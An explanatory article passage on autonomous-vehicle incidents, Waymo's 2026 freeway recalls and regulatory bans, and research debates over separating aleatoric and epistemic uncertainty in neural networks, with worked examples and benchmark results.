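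CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS San Francisco his car sped up in a construction zone despite the signs, the lights and the police in the distance. It is unclear from his account which of Waymo's two explanations applied.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and began to resume the trips on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car "may be" in one. Barmann reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) that the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

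The fix did not prevent eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo limited where its cars could drive so that they would encounter fewer closures, but three cars entered a coned-off area three days later (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents covered by the recall. At the end of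 November, Rivers wrote that Waymo still had no final remedy.

Of the 24 incidents in the two freeway recalls, at least 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. We would expect such clusters when many cars with the same software meet the same closure, and they make shared errors in a fleet a practical concern. The 24 incidents therefore provide less information than 24 independent tests of the software would.

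### Four ways to deal with uncertainty

Gansch and Adee, two researchers at the engineering company Bosch, proposed a useful way to compare such remedies in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They adapted an established scheme for dealing with faults and divided the methods into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. Applied to these incidents, it looks like this:

| Method | What engineers do | Examples |
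|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep the car out of situations it can't handle | No driverless freeway trips; limits on roads likely to flood |
| Removal | Find out what the system lacks and add it | Better recognition of construction zones; information about power outages |
| Tolerance | Keep the car safe while it is uncertain | Slowing when it may be in a construction zone; remote assistance; backup emergency braking |
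| Forecasting | Estimate how much uncertainty remains | Deciding whether the cars are ready to return to freeways |

A neural network's estimates of epistemic uncertainty mostly belong under tolerance, because they let the car respond when that uncertainty is high. Gansch and Adee recommend trying prevention first, since a car that never enters a situation needs no other protection from it. But they add that prevention and removal can't be enough on public roads, where engineers can't list every situation in advance.

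Waymo restricted its cars' operating domain faster than it updated their software. It applied the first flood restrictions on the day of the incident. Its software update for construction zones began about four weeks after the May incidents and took about two more weeks to reach the whole fleet. Restrictions also don't require engineers to understand exactly why the software failed.

Such limits require the company to know when a car is about to leave the permitted domain. A ban on freeways is easy to follow because a map shows which roads are freeways. Avoiding every freeway closure while still using freeways is harder, because workers may move cones and police may stop traffic without notice. This may be why Waymo's narrower limits of 6 November failed within three days. A restriction on roads likely to flood has the same weakness, since the company must predict where the water will be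 and so relies on an uncertain weather forecast instead of uncertain readings from the car's cameras.

Prevention also deprives passengers of the service and stops the cars from gaining driverless experience on those roads. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. This testing can provide examples for the next software update without relying on the software alone. California's 2026 rules let the regulator impose similarly specific limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

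Removing uncertainty is more permanent if it works, but the freeway recalls show how hard it is to know whether it has worked. Waymo's problem with school buses is another example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA is now examining whether the software update failed, because most of the violations it is looking at happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

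Gansch and Adee call a third kind of uncertainty ontological. It arises when a model lacks something relevant and nobody is aware of the gap. They compare it to predicting the orbits of two planets without knowing that there is a third. Under the definitions used for neural networks, this is an extreme form of epistemic uncertainty, but they keep it separate because it needs different remedies. Designers can hardly make a car tolerate something they never considered, so Gansch and Adee favour watching cars in use and updating the software when something unexpected happens.

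### What ISO 21448 asks about unknown hazards

Most of these incidents did not involve a broken part. The Uber car, for example, reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so it does not fully cover a system that works as designed but can't handle the situation. ISO 21448 addresses this problem, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. The International Organization for Standardization published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

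The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, for example by improving the software or restricting its use. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and present evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Gansch and Adee describe this aim as sufficiently reducing unknown unsafe scenarios.

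Nobody can count scenarios that nobody has thought of, but the rate at which new ones appear gives some indication. Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate for similar problems, such as how many species a survey has missed:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose a company has recorded 200 hazardous events, and 30 kinds of event have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next hazardous event will be of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15 percent. This is a forecast of uncertainty in Gansch and Adee's sense that does not depend on the car's own estimates.

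The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the company sorts its events. If it puts ramp closures, cones and police roadblocks into one category, fewer kinds of event will have occurred only once, so the estimate will fall even though the cars are no safer. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which is doubtful when a company expands to new cities or starts using freeways.

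### Choosing a label after the event

Companies seldom publish the probabilities their software calculated before a failure, which makes these systems harder to judge. The NTSB's unusually detailed timeline of the Tempe crash lists only the software's classifications, not its confidence in them. Waymo's recall reports contain even less detail. After the blackout, the company claimed that its data on stoppages were a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for withholding them, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote operator.

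The public record is also one-sided, because a car that correctly slows down for something strange and drives on safely does not cause a recall. We therefore can't use these incidents to calculate how often uncertainty estimates prevent accidents or how often they fail.

Even with full data, investigators could describe most of these failures in two ways:

| Incident | Why call it aleatoric? | Why call it epistemic? |
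|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2016 | The white trailer had little contrast with the bright sky | The software was not designed to identify crossing trucks |
| Uber, 2018 | A single moment's sensor data may not have shown clearly what she was | The software handled people crossing away from a crosswalk badly |
| Flooded road, 2026 | The surface of the water hid its depth | More examples of floods could have improved the software's judgement |
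| Hidden officer, 2026 | Passing vehicles blocked the view | The software had not kept the order to stop |

The choice depends partly on what information one assumes the car could have had. A camera image alone may not show how deep floodwater is. With a detailed map of the road's height, the car could estimate the depth by comparing the water's edge with the lowest point of the road. An engineer could therefore just as well say that the original car lacked knowledge.

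## Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

Whether the hidden depth of floodwater counts as noise or ignorance depends on what the engineer thinks the car could still find out. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made this argument about risk in structural engineering in *Aleatory or epistemic?* They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another.

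Suppose a car drives at night with only a colour camera, and 30 percent of the dark shapes it detects at the roadside are pedestrians. Pedestrians look the same as posts and bins in the colour images, so even after training on a million examples, the network can do no better than give each shape a 0.3 probability of being a pedestrian. Suppose the engineers then add a thermal camera whose images always distinguish people from objects. The network has never trained on thermal images, so at first its predictions are no better than before.

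| Stage | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera, fully trained | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Thermal camera added, no thermal training | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Thermal camera added, fully trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The street and the predictions are the same in the first and second rows, but in the second the engineers have a way to improve the predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that, in general, adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

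One could reply that a new sensor creates a new prediction problem and that the uncertainty in the old one is still aleatoric. This reply is less convincing when a system gathers more information through the inputs it already has. The ICLR Blogposts article describes a chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question. The input is text both before and after the question, and the right answer hasn't changed. The uncertainty is irreducible given the text so far, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning, the uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking. A car approaching a grey shape is in a similar position, because each new image may be clearer than the last until the car has to brake or drive on.

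Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, accept this dependence and define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce. They criticise earlier work on language models for calling uncertainty about an answer aleatoric when it came from the question's wording, even though that work had calculated how much a clarification would reduce it.

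Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric before the toss but epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, because lifting the hand would remove it. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies Press chapter by a panel that reviewed methods for assessing earthquake risk, points out that a rational person would bet the same way before the toss and while the coin is still covered.

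### Conflicting definitions

Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the sensors, the model and the data they expect to collect. But researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty measures. The ICLR Blogposts article lists nine schools of thought on the two terms, and some of these schools contradict each other.

Its main example is a learner that has ruled out all but two models. For a certain shape on the road, one model gives a probability of 0 that it is a pedestrian, and the other gives a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that could still be right, because only two are left.

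Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out conditions that any sensible measure should meet. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information does not meet this condition:

| Meaning of epistemic uncertainty | Only 0 and 1 remain | Every probability equally plausible |
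|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 1 bit, the maximum | 0.28 bits |
| Number of plausible models | Near the minimum | The maximum |
| Distance from the training data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |

The first two meanings are both useful. Disagreement measures how far the car's prediction could move if it learned which model was right. The number of plausible models is a closer measure of how much learning remains. A single labelled example would be enough to decide between probabilities of 0 and 1, but the engineers at the pedestrian crossing, who started with every probability equally plausible, still had a standard deviation of 0.10 after ten observations.

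Another difficulty is that the two parts add up to the total uncertainty, which cannot exceed 1 bit when there are two classes. If the aleatoric part is 1 bit, the epistemic part must be 0. An unfamiliar animal in dense fog therefore can't get a high value for both parts, although the fog and the unfamiliarity are both real.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the learner's epistemic uncertainty. When every probability is equally plausible, the usual formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues stress that the formula does not even give an upper or lower limit. Structural engineers have the same problem with wind. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* treats the wind on a building as random, but describes any model of that randomness as epistemic, because engineers derive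 the model from limited records and can improve it with more records.

Researchers also disagree about where to count the error of a model that is too simple. The crossing provides an example. Pedestrians there stepped out early more often in rain, but the engineers' model used one probability for all weather. After 10,000 observations, the variance has three sources:

| Source | Variance | Label if the model type is fixed | Label if engineers can change it |
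|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians' own unpredictability | 0.08 | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| Leaving out the weather | 0.01 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Limited number of observations | 0.000009 | Epistemic | Epistemic |

Those who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model of the chosen type would count the missing weather as aleatoric, because even unlimited data would not reduce that error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it. The epistemic share of the variance is 0.01 percent on the first view and 11 percent on the second. The second figure is more useful to engineers because it includes an error they could fix, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how well a better model would perform.

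### Several quantities with one name

Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper helped to make the two terms popular in machine learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the account in that paper and in related work from the same period uses each term for several different quantities:

| Term | What researchers usually want to know | Other quantities with the same name |
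|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | How uncertain the prediction would be after unlimited data | Noise in the training data; noise in the test data; the models' average entropy now |
| Epistemic | How much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty | Uncertainty about the weights; mutual information now |

The noise in training labels can differ a lot from the noise in test labels, for example when people draw boxes around cars hastily for the training set and carefully for the test set. Uncertainty about a network's weights also need not matter to its predictions. Swapping two units, along with their connections, gives different weights that produce exactly the same output.

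The usual formulas use the models available now to estimate what unlimited data would do, and with few data they can be badly wrong. At the crossing, suppose the true probability of stepping out early is 0.1 in all weather, and the engineers start from the uniform prior. Mutual information is their estimate of how much total uncertainty will eventually fall:

| Pedestrians watched | Stepped out early | Total uncertainty (bits) | Estimated fall (bits) | Actual fall (bits) |
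|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

After ten pedestrians, the estimate is only about a third of the right answer, even though this model is of the right type and the calculation is exact. The estimate can also be too high. If the true probability were 0.5, the starting uncertainty of 1 bit would never fall, yet the initial estimate would still be 0.28 bits.

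Bickford Smith and colleagues used exact calculations in two simple models and found large errors of this kind, which shrank as the data increased from 1 example to 1,000. They note that in some earlier experiments with small datasets, assuming that all the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

Yet mutual information often works well for choosing which examples to label. One suggested explanation is that it estimates how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters better than it estimates how far uncertainty will fall in the long run. Choosing the next example to label requires only the first estimate.

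Their third objection is that reducibility depends on which data someone will collect. Volvo's engineers could have added Swedish footage for years without reducing their system's uncertainty about kangaroos, while a few months in Australia might have reduced it considerably. Reducibility can stop depending on the choice of data if the model is of exactly the right type, the calculations are exact and the new data cover all possible inputs, but a driving network meets none of these conditions.

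### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and the losses it could lead to. Given a set of beliefs, uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action:

uncertainty = lowest expected loss among the possible actions

Variance and entropy, the two usual measures of uncertainty, are special cases of the lowest expected loss a decision can achieve. If the decision is to name one number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. If the decision is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the lowest expected loss is the entropy.

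A car has other losses. In the earlier example, hitting a pedestrian cost 100 and stopping needlessly cost 20:

| Probability of a pedestrian | Best action | Lowest expected loss | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Drive on | 5 | 0.29 |
| 1/6 | Either | 16.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | Stop | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Stop | 2 | 0.47 |

Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, where the car should clearly stop anyway. The expected loss is highest at a probability of one sixth, where better information would help the car most.

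The reducible part then depends on a specific plan for getting more data:

reducible uncertainty = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after the new data

With a pedestrian probability of 0.1, the expected loss was 10, and the radar reduced it to 2.8. So radar can remove 7.2 of the uncertainty, measured as expected loss. If 0.1 is already the right probability for such images, more training pictures would remove none of it. Engineers can compare adding radar with adding pictures without labelling the uncertainty as one kind or the other.

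This approach makes it clearer what the numbers mean, but engineers still have to specify the losses, and one perception system may serve dozens of decisions with different losses. It also relies on the model's own probabilities. If a network assigns a probability of 0.01 to an unfamiliar animal being an obstacle, its uncertainty will be low by this measure, however wrong that probability is. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and insist that engineers also test a model against outside evidence, because the model's own uncertainty is not enough to tell them whether to trust it.

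### Correlated estimates

In practice, the two estimates often rise and fall together. In a benchmark on ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between them, which is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the standard split into average entropy and mutual information, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

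Some correlation is unavoidable because images that people find ambiguous are also relatively rare in ImageNet, so both kinds of uncertainty should be high for them. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic uncertainty, calculated by a different formula. The correlation was at most 0.45, and they concluded that the formulas cause the rest. But human disagreement and the networks' estimates are both imperfect, and their errors could make the unavoidable correlation look smaller than it is.

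According to the ICLR Blogposts article, the aleatoric estimates in this benchmark were therefore about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, and the epistemic estimates were about as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting where people disagreed.

Mucsányi and colleagues did find one pair of estimates, the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty, with a correlation of only 0.15. The distance was unrelated to human disagreement, as an epistemic estimate should be, while the network's uncertainty was related to that disagreement. But the Mahalanobis detector was specially trained on corrupted images, so the pair might do less well with new kinds of input.

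*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) lists three suspected causes of such correlations: the formulas, the way deep networks learn by minimising a loss, and the collapse of epistemic estimates in large models. If the epistemic part almost vanishes, the total uncertainty is almost all aleatoric. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether engineers need to model both.

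### Changing one kind at a time

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation alone does not prove that a method has failed. If the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. At night, for example, distant cyclists may be both hard to see and rare in the training data.

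They also prove that testing each estimate separately is not enough. Suppose a method reports total uncertainty as both its aleatoric estimate and its epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate rises when the data become noisier, and the epistemic estimate rises when the data become scarcer, so the method passes both tests without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. A good method must also keep each estimate steady when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

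To check this, de Jong and colleagues ran two experiments on four datasets: CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, wine measurements and brain-signal recordings. In the first, they trained networks on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data are added, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay level. In the second, they shuffled between 0 and 100 percent of the labels, in steps of 10. This should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged.

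In the first experiment, the aleatoric estimate rose with more data for every type of model. Overfitting is a likely explanation, because it makes the noise estimate too low when data are scarce. The same may have happened in the radiotherapy study.

The researchers summarised the results in one score, the average of four errors. Two errors measure how far each estimate fails to follow its own kind of uncertainty, and two measure how strongly it follows the other kind. Zero is perfect. A method that reports total uncertainty under both names would score 0.5 if that total followed both changes perfectly, because it would make no error of the first sort and the largest possible error of the second. This gives a useful comparison for the average scores over the four datasets:

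| Method | Split by entropy | Split by learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.434 | 0.590 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect (switches off connections, not units) | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout (draws weights from a learned distribution) | 0.363 | 0.507 |

In the second column, the network learns a variance for its raw scores, an approach that de Jong and colleagues trace to Kendall and Gal. All four results in that column are worse than 0.5. The entropy split did better, but in most cases it only slightly beat using the same total twice.

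The result for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet was more encouraging:

| Requirement | Error |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate rises with label noise | 0.001 |
| Epistemic estimate rises when data are scarce | 0.026 |
| Epistemic estimate does not follow label noise | 0.015 |
| Aleatoric estimate does not follow the amount of data | 0.947 |

By this test, the ensemble separated epistemic uncertainty almost perfectly, but its aleatoric estimate still depended heavily on the amount of data. With two other formulas, the epistemic estimate followed label noise much more closely, with errors of 0.635 and 0.687.

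Pretraining also affected the results. When de Jong and colleagues started three networks from the same ImageNet weights and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were tiny and the score was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. They suggest that pretraining could explain some of Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet results, which came from a pretrained network. It can't explain all of the correlations, because those on CIFAR-10 were even higher and, according to de Jong and colleagues, came from a model trained from scratch.

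Their second experiment may be too strict. Noisier labels carry less information, so adding noise should also increase uncertainty about which model is right. In the linear regression described earlier, with ten features, a broad prior and 40 training examples, raising the noise variance from 4 to 8 increases the true epistemic variance from 0.91 to 1.67. Even a perfect estimate would rise with the noise and fail a test that requires no correlation.

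De Jong and colleagues acknowledge another limit that matters more for a car. Their scores describe averages over a dataset, so a method can behave correctly on average and still give the wrong label to the one object in front of the vehicle.

### Artificial data with known answers

Neither Mucsányi and colleagues nor de Jong and colleagues could know the true uncertainty for each input. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) solved this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* by keeping the real inputs of 13 datasets and generating the answers themselves. Because they chose the process that produced the answers, they could calculate which functions were still plausible given the training data, and compare the estimates of 17 methods with the correct values.

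They define epistemic uncertainty by the error that the network in use should expect, averaged over those plausible functions. For squared error, it has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = variance among the plausible answers + (their mean − the network's prediction)²

Suppose the plausible distances to a pedestrian have a mean of 20 metres and a variance of 1, but the network predicts 23 metres. Its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + 3² = 10. If all the members of an ensemble predict close to 23 metres, their disagreement may give an estimate of only 1.

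Most of the 17 methods gave estimates closer to the variance among plausible answers than to the full epistemic uncertainty, so they missed the network's bias. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. The datasets were tables of numbers, so the ranking may be different for camera images.

Wizgall and colleagues' definition also gives a high epistemic uncertainty to a network that guesses correctly about an object it has never trained on. Some researchers instead define epistemic uncertainty as the network's actual excess error, which is zero in this case, although nobody could have known in advance that the guess was right.

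Better designs can probably separate the two kinds of uncertainty more fully. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own part of the network and its own training target. The epistemic part learns to predict reducible errors, and the aleatoric part learns from lasting ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement among annotators. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without making predictions worse. But the method needs a record of which examples are ambiguous. De Jong and colleagues' argument also applies here, because a lower correlation doesn't prove that either estimate is right.

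### Keeping the distinction as a rough guide

Few of these critics want to abandon the distinction. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider it useful because it shows which uncertainties engineers could reduce. The more important reason, in their view, is that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, as in a fleet of cars with the same unknown flaw.

Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart also suggests what to try next. de Jong and colleagues give the example that a person may be able to identify an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, while an object hidden in the picture requires a new picture. Even so, they warn that separate estimates of the two kinds are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" in high-stakes uses. The ICLR Blogposts article recommends keeping both terms as a rough description, then stating exactly what one means and which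 task the estimate is for.

A decision rule that depends on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is random needs more than a rough division between the two. Suppose one earthquake model treats a damaging earthquake at a site as a random event with a probability of 1 percent a year. Another gives the site a 10 percent chance of having an active fault, and sets the probability at 10 percent a year if the fault exists and zero if it doesn't. The mean probability is 1 percent in both models, but the median is 1 percent in the first and zero in the second, because the second treats most of the uncertainty as epistemic. The National Academies Press chapter warns that a decision based on the median depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model. Similarly, a car that stops whenever its epistemic uncertainty passes a limit could behave differently after engineers replace the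 model, even if every predicted probability stays the same.

The panel makes an exception for decisions that later evidence could overturn, such as the design of a building that would need expensive changes if a new estimate of the risk exceeded a legal limit. Planners of such a building should consider how far the estimate might move during the building's life. That depends on how much uncertainty new evidence might resolve in that time, which can be much less than the total epistemic uncertainty.

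The advice to focus on aleatoric uncertainty with large datasets and epistemic uncertainty with small ones has the same problem. It makes sense only once someone has specified the sensors, the type of model, the future data and the treatment of model error. At the crossing, changing only the treatment of model error changed the epistemic share from 0.01 to 11 percent. Estimates from networks can also exaggerate the effect of dataset size. If the aleatoric estimate is too low with little data and rises as more arrives, its share of the total will grow even if the noise has not changed.

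The advice about safety-critical and real-time systems depends less on the labels, because engineers can test how many unfamiliar objects an estimate detects, how often it gives a false alarm and how long it takes. The ICLR Blogposts article describes some recent methods that first check whether an input is too far from the training data and then check the classifier's ordinary uncertainty. Either check can stop the system from making a prediction, so if an unfamiliar animal appears in fog, it doesn't matter which one raises the alarm.
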